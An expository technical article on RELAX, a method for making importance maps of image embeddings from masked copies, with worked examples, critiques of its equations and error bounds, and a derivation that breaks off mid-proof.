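# Explaining image embeddings by comparing them with embeddings of perturbed copies

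## Feature extractors, embeddings and the problem of explaining them

A feature extractor is a function that turns an image into a list of numbers of fixed length. This list is the image's embedding, which many papers call a "representation". Embeddings make images easy to compare. Two photographs of the same breed of dog should have embeddings that are close together, so a search engine can use one photograph to find the other. A small classifier can also learn a new task from the embeddings without the pixels. An encoder is a feature extractor that is a trained neural network. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, produces 2,048 numbers per image, and the largest recent encoders produce twice that.

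The numbers in an embedding are unlabelled, so reading them doesn't show which parts of the image shaped it. To identify those parts, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021) proposed *RELAX*, which hides parts of the image, computes the embedding of each altered copy, and assigns importance to the regions whose presence keeps the copy's embedding close to the original embedding.

"Close" usually refers to direction. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $h$ and $h'$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

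$$s(h,h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and two images had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A third image at (6, 8) has similarity 1 with the first, because it points the same way and cosine similarity ignores length. An image at (4, 0) has similarity 12/20 = 0.6 with the first. Vectors at right angles have similarity 0 and opposite vectors have similarity −1, but negative values cannot occur with a network like ResNet-50 because its last step leaves no number below zero.

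### Where the numbers come from

Most of the encoders at issue here learn by self-supervised learning, that is, from unlabelled images, with a task made out of the images themselves. SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the standard example of the contrastive kind. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The network must then pick out, for each variant, its partner among the other $2N-1$. For partners $i$ and $j$ the loss is

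$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training pulls partners together and pushes all other pairs apart. The vectors $z$ come from a small extra network on top of the encoder. Chen and colleagues throw that part away after training and keep the 2,048 numbers underneath.

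They also noticed that a network could solve the matching task by comparing colours, without regard to what the picture shows, because crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours and a colour histogram alone is enough to tell many images apart. They conjectured that this shortcut is why cropping works so much better when combined with colour distortion.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduces SwAV, a training method that avoids comparing pairs of images. SwAV learns about 3,000 reference vectors, called prototypes, and gives each variant of an image a code that records how strongly the variant belongs to each prototype. The network is trained to predict one variant's code from the embedding of another variant of the same image. It could do this trivially by giving every image the same code, so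 Caron and colleagues force the images in each batch to spread evenly over the prototypes.

DINOv3 is the obvious current encoder to know. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, mainly on 1.689 billion images selected from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The training method descends from SwAV and uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. As *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes for the predecessor DINOv2, the teacher assigns one view of an image to prototypes and the student predicts that assignment from another view. In a second task, the student gets an image with some patches missing and predicts the teacher's assignments for them. DINOv3 adds a late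 training phase, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities among an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

A year later, DINOv3 is still widely used. In *C-RADIOv4*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a new encoder to imitate DINOv3 and two other models, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) includes DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound images. However, *CODI* (2026) reports a segmentation score 1.2 points higher than with DINOv3's Gram anchoring, in a comparison with small models.

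Not all feature extractors are learned. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs introduced in 2005, record the directions of edges using a fixed, hand-designed procedure. The output is still a vector, so we can ask which parts of the image affect it, just as we can with a learned extractor.

### One map needs one number

An importance map scores each region of an image by how much the model's output depends on it. These maps can help explain a model's mistakes. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a ResNet-50 classifier labels a photograph of several sheep with "cow" among other classes. The importance map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, which suggests that this sheep led to the error. Petsiuk and colleagues guess that the training data had few black sheep.

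A simple way to make such a map is to cover part of the image and see how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object or relies on the surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

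Someone has to choose the size of the grey square, and the size changes the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth. The square also hides only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two birds and either is enough for the class "bird", covering one changes little, so the map may give both a low score.

RISE replaces the square with random masks. A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and multiplying it with the image darkens some regions and leaves others alone. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse random pattern of zeros and ones, enlarge it so that the edges become soft, and repeat this many times, so that regions disappear in all sorts of combinations. For a classifier score $f$, an image $I$ and a random mask $M$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

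$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

where $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In words, this is the average score over the copies in which the pixel is visible. (The conditional form is exact for masks of pure zeros and ones; with soft edges, RISE uses a weighted average, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.) RISE needs no access to the inside of the network, only its answers.

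In that formula $f$ returns a single number. Petsiuk and colleagues require this when they define the model as a function with a "scalar confidence score", and nearly every other method requires it too. Grad-CAM weights a network's internal activation maps by the gradient of a class score. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) writes both Grad-CAM and the sliding square in terms of one output $c$. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's predictions, and layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the value of one output neuron backwards to the pixels. In an appendix to the journal version of RELAX, Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) conclude that neither LIME nor layer-wise relevance propagation carries over easily to an encoder, which returns a vector and has no class to explain.

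### Why not explain the coordinates?

Nobody knows what any of the 2,048 numbers stands for, so treating each as a separate score and drawing 2,048 maps would produce maps that are hard to interpret. A classifier's outputs have known meanings because training ties one to "goldfish" and another to "pomeranian". SimCLR trains without labels, and its loss depends on the vectors $z$ only through their cosine similarities, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together. Two encoders could therefore give every pair of images the same similarity and still have quite different numbers in position 17.

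*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) shows that a visual property can correspond to a change across a whole embedding vector. The researchers trained a network to rebuild images from an encoder's output, which has a vector of 768 numbers for each position in the image. They swapped red and blue in the rebuilt image by applying the same orthogonal matrix, which can mix all 768 coordinates, to every vector. This is only weak evidence that colour has no coordinate of its own, because they searched only among orthogonal matrices.

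Another option is to average. The gradient of one coordinate says how fast that coordinate changes as each pixel changes, and for an embedding $f(X)$ with $D$ coordinates one can take the mean over all of them:

$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f(X)_d$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues use this as the baseline for their own method, and call it the most straightforward extension of gradient maps to embeddings. Its serious flaw is that opposite gradients cancel. Suppose that, in the earlier image with embedding (3, 4), brightening a certain pixel raises the first number exactly as fast as it lowers the second. The embedding starts to move towards (4, 3), so its direction changes, but the mean of the two gradients is zero and the map shows the pixel as irrelevant. The mean of the gradients is the gradient of the mean, so the map explains how the average of all the coordinates responds to each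 pixel, and few people who use embeddings care about that average.

Taking absolute values before averaging would stop the cancellation, but it would not fix a second problem that Wickstrøm and colleagues raise. Many coordinates carry no relevant information about the particular image, and their maps add noise to the average.

Another option is to train a classifier on top of the encoder and explain its class score, which is a single number. This may be the right choice for someone who cares about one particular task. But it requires labels, which is a drawback when the encoder was meant to avoid the need for them. It also explains the encoder and the classifier together. A classifier for dogs may not use most of the information in the embedding, and the map will then omit regions that strongly affect the embedding.

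### Similarity to the original

The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a perturbed copy and the original image gives a single number for the effect of the perturbation. For example, a photograph of a cat in front of a wall might have the embedding (3, 4). If hiding part of the wall changes the embedding to (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96. If hiding the cat changes it to (4, 0), the similarity is 0.6. By this measure, the embedding depends more on the cat than on that part of the wall. The comparison doesn't require the label "cat" or an interpretation of either coordinate.

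Each altered copy now has one score, which can replace the class probability used in the older methods. RELAX is essentially RISE with this substitution. It scores each pixel by averaging the similarity over many random masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. Cosine similarity is a natural choice for an encoder like SimCLR, whose training loss also uses it, but it misses any region that affects only the length of the embedding.

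Ordinary gradient methods can't use the similarity at the original image. That image has similarity 1 with itself, the highest possible value, and at a smooth maximum the gradient is zero for every pixel. The similarity is informative only after a finite change to the image, such as hiding regions of it.

Zeiler and Fergus had compared the vectors of an image and its covered copy before 2021, in the same paper as the grey square. They took five frontal pictures of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and subtracted the vector of the covered image from that of the original. Then they checked whether the differences had the same signs from dog to dog. In the fifth layer of the network, the disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed covers. In the seventh layer, this gap had almost disappeared. They wanted to know whether the network matches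 eyes with eyes across different pictures, and they did not turn the differences into a map. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe RELAX as the first method to produce importance maps for embeddings.

### Equal accuracy, different evidence

Embeddings need explaining in practice because of how people judge encoders. They usually freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its embeddings and report the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Caron and colleagues got 75.3% for a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV, against 76.5% for the same network trained with labels. People could naturally infer from this small gap that the two networks have learned much the same thing.

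Similar accuracy on a later task does not mean that two embeddings rely on the same parts of the input, as Wickstrøm and colleagues point out in their introduction. Suppose that every cow in a test set stands on grass. A linear classifier could find all the cows using embeddings that reflect the animal, and another could do so using embeddings that reflect the grass. Their accuracies would be identical, but they would give different results for a cow on a beach. Allakhverdov and colleagues likewise observe that task results show which encoder performs best but not how it represents an image.

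Even for a single encoder, one accuracy figure can hide a weakness. While Siméoni and colleagues were training DINOv3, its classification accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily throughout. After about 200,000 training steps, however, the network began to get worse at segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object, and the largest model ended up below its own early level. The classification score didn't show this decline, but a second benchmark did, and that benchmark was available because other people had labelled the pixels. For an encoder trained on unlabelled medical scans or satellite images, there may be no second benchmark, and sometimes there is no benchmark at all. An importance map needs only the encoder and an image, so one can compute maps for two encoders on the same picture and see whether the encoders depend on the same regions.

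## Computing an importance map from masked copies

To compute a map for one image, Wickstrøm and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Embed the original image $X$ to get $h = f(X)$.
2. Draw a random mask $M$ of the same size as the image.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, and embed the result to get $\bar h = f(X \odot M)$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $s(h, \bar h)$.
5. Give every pixel a credit equal to $s$ times its own mask value.
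6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 3,000 masks and average each pixel's credits.

Suppose a mask leaves a dog's head fully visible, dims its collar by half and hides the lawn, and the copy's similarity to the original is 0.9. The head's pixels get a credit of 0.9, the collar's 0.45 and the lawn's 0. Over many masks, a pixel's average credit is high if the similarity tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

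The importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is its average credit over every mask that the random procedure could produce:

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[s(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\right]$$

There are far too many possible masks to embed them all, so RELAX estimates this expectation with the mean over a sample of $N$ masks:

$$\bar R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)$$

Wickstrøm and colleagues used an error bound to choose $N = 3{,}000$. In RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues also divide the result by the pixel's expected visibility $\mathbb{E}[M_{ij}]$, a step the RELAX formula doesn't include.

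### Drawing the masks

The simplest random mask would keep or hide each pixel by a coin toss. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided this for two reasons. First, slight changes to scattered pixels can have an adversarial effect, shifting the network's output a lot. Second, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and so $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, and a good estimate would need a larger sample of them. Coin tosses would also leave about half the pixels of every object in place, so they would rarely hide an object completely.

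RELAX uses their method for making masks, which starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The program enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position, so the cell boundaries fall in different places from one mask to the next.

The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between the grid's values with weighted averages of the nearest four. The mask value is 0.5 halfway between a visible and a hidden cell, and 0.25 where one visible and three hidden cells meet. The mask therefore adds no sharp edges that could affect the network's output, and the finished map is smooth. Where the mask is 0, the pixel becomes 0, which is black, or an average colour if the software has already centred the colour values on zero.

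Petsiuk and colleagues set $p$ to 1/2, so a typical mask shows about half of the image. Every mask value is a weighted average of cells that are each 1 with probability $p$, so its expected value is $p$ at every pixel, including the corners.

### Why cosine similarity

Wickstrøm and colleagues give three reasons for choosing cosine similarity as $s$. First, they cite Liu and others (2021), who argued that the angle of a network's vectors preserves the essential meaning and the length does not. Second, cosine similarity has no settings to adjust. Alternatives such as the radial basis function, which turns distance into similarity at a rate the user picks, need careful tuning, and without labels there is no way to check which setting is best. Third, cosine similarity matches the training loss of encoders like SimCLR. This last reason doesn't apply to an encoder trained with class labels, but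 they consider the other two sufficient there.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, which takes length into account, on a sample of 100 images. They scored the maps with the pointing game, which measures the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on a labelled object. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard labelled dataset, a ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 85.0% with cosine similarity and 31.7% with Euclidean distance. SimCLR scored 88.7% and 34.7%. They take this as a sign that the angle carries more of the relevant information.

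That conclusion may be too strong. A distance is small when two embeddings are alike, so the formula for $R$ gives the most important regions the lowest scores unless the sign of the distance is reversed. Wickstrøm and colleagues don't state whether they reversed it. The pointing-game scores were around 30%, while every gradient method they tried on the same encoders got at least 48%. Scores that low are about what one might expect from maps that rank the most important regions lowest. The other arguments for cosine similarity don't depend on this experiment.

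### Eight masks worked out by hand

To illustrate the formula, suppose an image has three regions, A, B and C. Each is visible with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so there are eight equally likely masks. Let the feature extractor return the embedding $(2A, B)$, where each letter is 1 if its region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. This extractor responds to A twice as strongly as to B and does not respond to C.

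The original image has all three regions visible, so its embedding is (2, 1), with length $\sqrt 5$. If only A and C are visible, the embedding is (2, 0) and the similarity is $4/(2\sqrt 5) = 0.894$. If only B and C are visible, the embedding is (0, 1) and the similarity is $1/\sqrt 5 = 0.447$. If A and B are hidden, the embedding is (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine similarity is undefined. This example uses 0 instead.

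| A | B | C | Embedding | Similarity $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0.894 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.447 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.447 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

For each region, the formula adds up the similarities of the four masks that show it and divides by eight:

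$$R_A = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.894 + 0.894}{8} = 0.474$$

$$R_B = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.447 + 0.447}{8} = 0.362$$

$$R_C = \frac{1 + 0.894 + 0.447 + 0}{8} = 0.293$$

The order is right, but C has a score of 0.293, more than 60% of A's, although the extractor ignores it completely. (The same sum with Euclidean distances gives 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.655 for C, so an unreversed distance would rank the ignored region first.)

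### The background score

C's score of 0.293 comes from masks in which other visible regions produce the similarity. Half of the masks that keep A visible also show C, and each of those masks contributes the same value to both regions' scores.

The definition of covariance makes this exact. The covariance of two random quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so $\text{Cov}(s, M) = \mathbb{E}[sM] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M]$. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[sM]$ is the RELAX score, and rearranging gives

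$$R = \text{Cov}(s, M) + \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M]$$

The covariance measures whether the similarity tends to be higher when the region is visible. For C it is zero, because the similarity is the same whether C is visible or hidden. C's score is therefore just $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[M]$, the background score that a region gets even if the feature extractor ignores it. In the example, the mean similarity over all eight masks is 0.585 and the mean visibility is 1/2, so the background score is 0.293. A and B get this score plus their covariances, which are 0.181 and 0.069.

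Dividing $R$ by the average visibility, as RISE does, makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't remove the background:

$$\frac{R}{\mathbb{E}[M]} = \mathbb{E}[s] + \frac{\text{Cov}(s, M)}{\mathbb{E}[M]}$$

The divided score is the average similarity of the copies in which the region is visible, at least for masks containing only zeros and ones. For C, this is the average similarity of all copies. Subtracting this average from every region's score gives C a score of zero.

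| Region | $R = \mathbb{E}[sM]$ | Divided by average visibility | Minus mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.474 | 0.947 | 0.362 |
| B | 0.362 | 0.724 | 0.138 |
| C | 0.293 | 0.585 | 0 |

The last column answers a question that people actually have about a region: how much more does a copy resemble the original, on average, when we know that this region is visible? For A the answer is 0.362. (B has the same number in another column, which is a coincidence.)

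The same problem had already come up with classifiers. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, observed that RISE maps contain no zeros, so there is no clear threshold between pixels that matter and pixels that don't. They replaced the RISE score with a difference, the average class probability when the pixel is visible minus the average when it is hidden:

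$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 0]$$

They prove that a pixel scores zero if the classifier's output never depends on whether the mask shows it. Their method needs no extra computation, since it only changes the weight of each masked copy from $M/p$ to $(M - p)/(p(1 - p))$. It doesn't require a class probability, so it works with similarities too. In the three-region example it gives 0.724, 0.276 and 0. These are twice the values in the last column of the table, because that column compares the average when a region is visible with the overall average, while their method compares it with the average when the region is hidden.

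The background score also depends on $p$, even for the same image and extractor. If each region in the example is visible with probability 0.9, the undivided score of C rises from 0.293 to 0.838, and that of A is 0.890. The masked copies are then so similar to the original that nearly all of every score is background.

In a real map, subtraction won't bring every ignored pixel to zero. C's visibility was independent of A's and B's, but neighbouring pixels depend on the same cells of the coarse grid. A patch of wall beside a cat's ear tends to be visible when the ear is, so its covariance with the similarity is positive and the map assigns it some of the ear's importance. With a 7 by 7 grid, pixels up to 70 pixels apart, nearly a third of the image's width, can depend on the same cell. The halo around an object in a RELAX map may therefore come from the masks alone.

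### What the colours hide

People mostly look at importance maps as colours laid over the photograph, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit each map, so that the lowest score in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\text{colour} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

In the example, this puts A at 1, B at 0.38 and C at 0. All three columns of scores give the same colours, because stretching cancels any constant added to the whole map or multiplied by it. The coloured map looks as if the background score had been removed. That impression is correct here, because the extractor does ignore the lowest-scoring region.

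Blue in a stretched map marks the lowest-scoring region in that image, but the extractor may still use that region. If we crop the picture to remove C, B becomes the lowest-scoring region and appears in the same blue that C had, though the extractor uses B. In a close-up that a single object fills, even the lowest-scoring pixel may affect the embedding considerably.

An ignored region can also appear in a warmer colour than one that the extractor uses. For example, an extractor might, like the classifier in the Pomeranian example, respond to a ball only when the dog is hidden. Suppose it returns the embedding (1, 1) when the dog is hidden and the ball is visible, and (1, 0) otherwise. The original shows both, so its embedding is (1, 0). With each region visible half the time, the divided scores are 1 for the dog, 0.927 for an ignored wall and 0.854 for the ball. The ball scores below the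 wall because, on average, its presence moves the copies away from the original. After stretching, the dog is red, the ball is blue and the wall is in the middle of the scale. A reader would wrongly conclude that the wall matters somewhat and the ball not at all. Subtracting the mean similarity instead gives +0.073 for the dog, 0 for the wall and −0.073 for the ball, and the negative score shows that the ball affects the embedding.

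Stretching also discards the size of the effect. If every similarity $s$ in the three-region example is replaced with $0.8 + 0.2s$, even a copy with A and B hidden has similarity 0.8, and the divided scores become 0.989, 0.945 and 0.917. Each region has a fifth of its former effect, but the coloured map is unchanged. Real encoders may well be closer to this case, since Wickstrøm and colleagues remark that a similarity of 0 is highly unlikely when the masks never remove all the information in an image.

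The same problem affects comparisons between images. Hatakeyama and colleagues show two RISE maps, one with scores from 0.016 to 0.023 and the other with scores from 0.375 to 0.550. If each map has its own colour scale, the reddest pixel in the first represents a much lower score than the bluest pixel in the second. The maps would be less misleading if the mean similarity had a neutral colour and all maps meant to be compared used one scale, with the numbers printed beside it.

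### The equation and the pseudocode differ

Anyone who programs RELAX from the sample mean above gets different numbers from someone who follows the published pseudocode. The pseudocode describes what Wickstrøm and colleagues call the one-pass version, which updates the map after every mask and computes an uncertainty for each pixel along the way. For the importance, the update at mask $n$ is

$$R^{(n)} = R^{(n-1)} + M(n)\,\frac{s_n - R^{(n-1)}}{W(n)}$$

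where $W(n)$ is the sum of the pixel's mask values so far. Multiplying both sides by $W(n)$, and using $W(n) - M(n) = W(n-1)$, turns this into

$$W(n)\,R^{(n)} = W(n-1)\,R^{(n-1)} + M(n)\,s_n$$

So each mask adds $M(n)\,s_n$ to the product of $W$ and $R$. The map starts at zero, and after $N$ masks the result is

$$R^{(N)} = \frac{\sum_n M(n)\,s_n}{\sum_n M(n)}$$

This is the divided score. (The pseudocode starts $W$ at a small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, which makes no practical difference.) For region C, the four masks that show it have similarities 1, 0.894, 0.447 and 0, so the running values are 1, 0.947, 0.780 and 0.585. The masks that hide C don't change the value, so the result is 0.585, whereas the equation gives 0.293.

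The mismatch was already in the preprint by Wickstrøm and colleagues, and the journal version keeps both formulas. They say they used the one-pass version for all their experiments, so their published results should be for the divided score. The divided formula also appears in a theorem that connects RELAX with density estimation, where they describe the two forms as proportional.

One of their checks also suggests that the code included the division throughout. On 50 images, they compared the one-pass version with a two-pass version, which computes the importance first and the uncertainty afterwards. The difference was very small and shrank as the number of masks grew. If the two-pass code had used the sample mean as printed, without the division, one version would have converged to twice the values of the other at $p = 1/2$. Presumably the two-pass code divides as well, unless they rescaled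 the maps before comparing them.

With unlimited masks, dividing by average visibility would hardly matter, since every pixel has the same expected visibility and the division would scale all scores equally. With 3,000 masks, some pixels are visible more often than others by chance. If a broken feature extractor returned the same vector for every image, every copy would have similarity 1, and a pixel's undivided score would be its average visibility. This varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 0.009. A stretched colour scale would spread those differences over the whole range from blue to red. Since neighbouring pixels share grid cells, the map would show smooth coloured patches that could pass for a real explanation. With division, every pixel would score 1 and the map would correctly be blank.

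For the same reason, the best way to remove the background is to start from the divided score and subtract the mean similarity of the sample:

$$\hat R_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n s_n\,M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n$$

For the broken extractor, this is zero everywhere. Hatakeyama and colleagues use the fixed number $p$ in their weights instead of each pixel's actual visibility, which would leave chance variation with a standard deviation of up to 0.037. This variation hardly matters when the score is a class probability of 0.02, but similarities are often close to 1, and a real effect may be no larger than the noise.

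### The cost in encoder passes

Computing a map with 3,000 masks takes 3,001 passes through the encoder, one for the original and one for each masked copy. The published pseudocode, taken literally, takes 6,000 because it embeds the original again each time through the loop. Embedding the original once before the loop nearly halves the number of passes without changing the map.

The rest of the calculation takes little time by comparison. Each mask requires one cosine similarity between two vectors and one multiplication and addition per pixel. The total time therefore depends almost entirely on the encoder, and 3,001 passes through the largest DINOv3 network take much longer than 3,001 passes through a ResNet-50. The copies don't depend on one another, so a program can embed them in batches, and it doesn't need to compute gradients.

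Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend the one-pass version because the two-pass version needs twice as many masks. But the one-pass version saves computation only if the two-pass version embeds every masked copy again to compute the uncertainty. The two-pass version could instead store the 3,000 similarities, which take almost no memory, and regenerate the same masks from a saved random seed.

Older methods vary widely in how much computation they need. The mean-gradient baseline takes one forward and one backward pass. For their comparison with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues slid a square 64 pixels wide across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which makes 441 positions. For RISE, they used 4,000 masks with the VGG16 network and 8,000 with ResNet-50, and they acknowledge that the method is "heavy in computation".

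A few thousand passes are manageable for a single photograph, but evaluation takes much more compute because each new image needs its own full set of passes. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on 1,000 images from each dataset and repeated every run three times with new masks, for a total of 9 million masked copies per encoder and dataset.

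## How many masks are needed and what the theorems guarantee

A RELAX map is an estimate from 3,000 random masks, and a fresh sample of masks gives a slightly different map. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove three theorems about the method, and Theorem 1 concerns the size of this sampling error. It assumes that the similarity $s$ always lies between 0 and 1. Pick an error $t$ and a small probability $\delta$. If the number of masks satisfies

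$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

then, for any one pixel, the estimate $\bar R_{ij}$ misses the true score $R_{ij}$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $\delta$.

The proof rests on McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity $g$ computed from $N$ independent random inputs. Suppose that replacing the $n$-th input, with the others fixed, can change $g$ by at most $c_n$. Then

$$P\left(|g - \mathbb{E}[g]| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_n c_n^2}\right)$$

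In other words, $g$ rarely strays far from its mean if no single input has much influence on it. Here the inputs are the masks and $g$ is $\bar R_{ij}$. Mask $n$ contributes $s_n M_{ij}(n)/N$ to the average. Both $s_n$ and $M_{ij}(n)$ lie between 0 and 1, so the contribution lies between 0 and $1/N$, and replacing the mask changes $\bar R_{ij}$ by at most $c_n = 1/N$. The sum of the $N$ squares is $N \times 1/N^2 = 1/N$, which gives

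$$P\left(|\bar R_{ij} - R_{ij}| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the theorem. The masks must be independent of one another for this argument to hold, but neighbouring pixels within a mask can depend on each other in any way.

### The claim about 3,000 masks

For $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 5.298. With 3,000 masks, the theorem then gives an error of

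$$t = \sqrt{\frac{5.298}{2 \times 3000}} \approx 0.030$$

An error of 0.01 is a third of that. Because $t$ appears squared, it takes about nine times as many masks, or 26,492.

In the preprint, however, Wickstrøm and colleagues write that their 3,000 masks ensure an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. This doesn't follow from the theorem. With $N = 3000$ and $t = 0.01$, the bound on the probability of a larger error is $2e^{-0.6} = 1.10$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The journal version repeats the claim unchanged.

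The claim could still be true, because the bound is conservative. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the error on 10 photographs from PASCAL VOC and found it much lower than the bound. As the true scores, they used maps from 10,000 masks, averaged over 10 runs. They attribute the gap to the assumption that the similarity can be as low as 0, which rarely happens. This can't be the explanation, because the bound depends on the range of the product $sM$, which is 0 whenever the mask hides the pixel, whatever the similarity.

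A more likely reason is that McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range of the contributions, so it has to hold even when they are as spread out as the range allows. The measured error is also an average, while the theorem bounds the error that is exceeded at most 1% of the time. For normally distributed errors, the level exceeded 1% of the time is about 3.2 times the average error.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $sM$ from mask to mask, the mean over $N$ masks has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Under the normal approximation, 99% of its errors are smaller than $2.576\,\sigma/\sqrt N$. For this bound to be below 0.01 with 3,000 masks, as the claim requires, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.21.

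In the three-region example, $\sigma$ for region C is 0.405, and the 99% error with 3,000 masks would be 0.019. Masks with soft edges vary less because each mask value is a weighted average of up to four coin tosses, each with variance 1/4 at $p = 1/2$. The squared weights add up to $(2/3)^2$ on average over a pixel's possible positions between the grid points, so the mask value has a variance of about 1/9 and a standard deviation of about 1/3. If the similarity were the same for every copy, $\sigma$ would be a third of that similarity, and the claim would hold only for similarities up to about 0.64.

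Real similarities can be higher. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that runs RELAX several times on the same image. The version published in 2025 plots the scores of one ResNet-50 map, which run from about 0.79 to 0.81. These must be divided scores, because an undivided score cannot exceed the pixel's average visibility, which is close to 0.5. The average similarity for this image was therefore about 0.8. The undivided scores would have a 99% error of roughly 0.0125, while the whole map would run only from about 0.395 to 0.405, so sampling error could easily hide the pattern. Whether an error of 0.01 is small enough depends on how much the scores in the map differ, not on the full range from 0 to 1.

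### All pixels, negative similarities and the divided score

Theorem 1 covers one pixel, chosen before the masks are drawn. It doesn't cover the reddest pixel in a finished map, because a reader picks that pixel for its high estimate, which may be high by chance. A guarantee for the reddest pixel has to cover all pixels at once.

The probability that at least one pixel has a large error is at most the sum of the pixels' separate probabilities. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so we can allow each a probability of $\delta/50{,}176$. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2 \times 50{,}176/\delta)$, which is 16.12 for $\delta = 0.01$. With 3,000 masks, the probability that every pixel's error is below 0.052 is at least 0.99. The guarantee is again conservative because neighbouring pixels share grid cells and tend to have the same errors.

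The theorem also assumes that $s$ is never negative. Wickstrøm and colleagues justify this in a footnote by assuming that the embeddings contain no negative numbers, as with ResNet-50. But in an appendix they apply RELAX to two vision transformers, ViT and MAE, whose embeddings contain negative numbers. The similarity can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, so each mask can change the average by up to $2/N$ instead of $1/N$, and the same guarantee requires four times as many masks. Theorem 1 as stated therefore doesn't apply to these encoders, although the practical effect is probably small because a masked copy's similarity to its original is rarely negative.

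It doesn't apply to the published maps either. The theorem is about the sample mean, whereas the one-pass code divides by the sum of the mask values, which is itself random. A similar bound holds for the divided score, with a slightly longer proof. Let $r = R/p$ be the true divided score and let all similarities lie between $a$ and $b$. The estimate exceeds $r$ by at least $t$ exactly when

$$\sum_n M(n)\,(s_n - r - t) \ge 0$$

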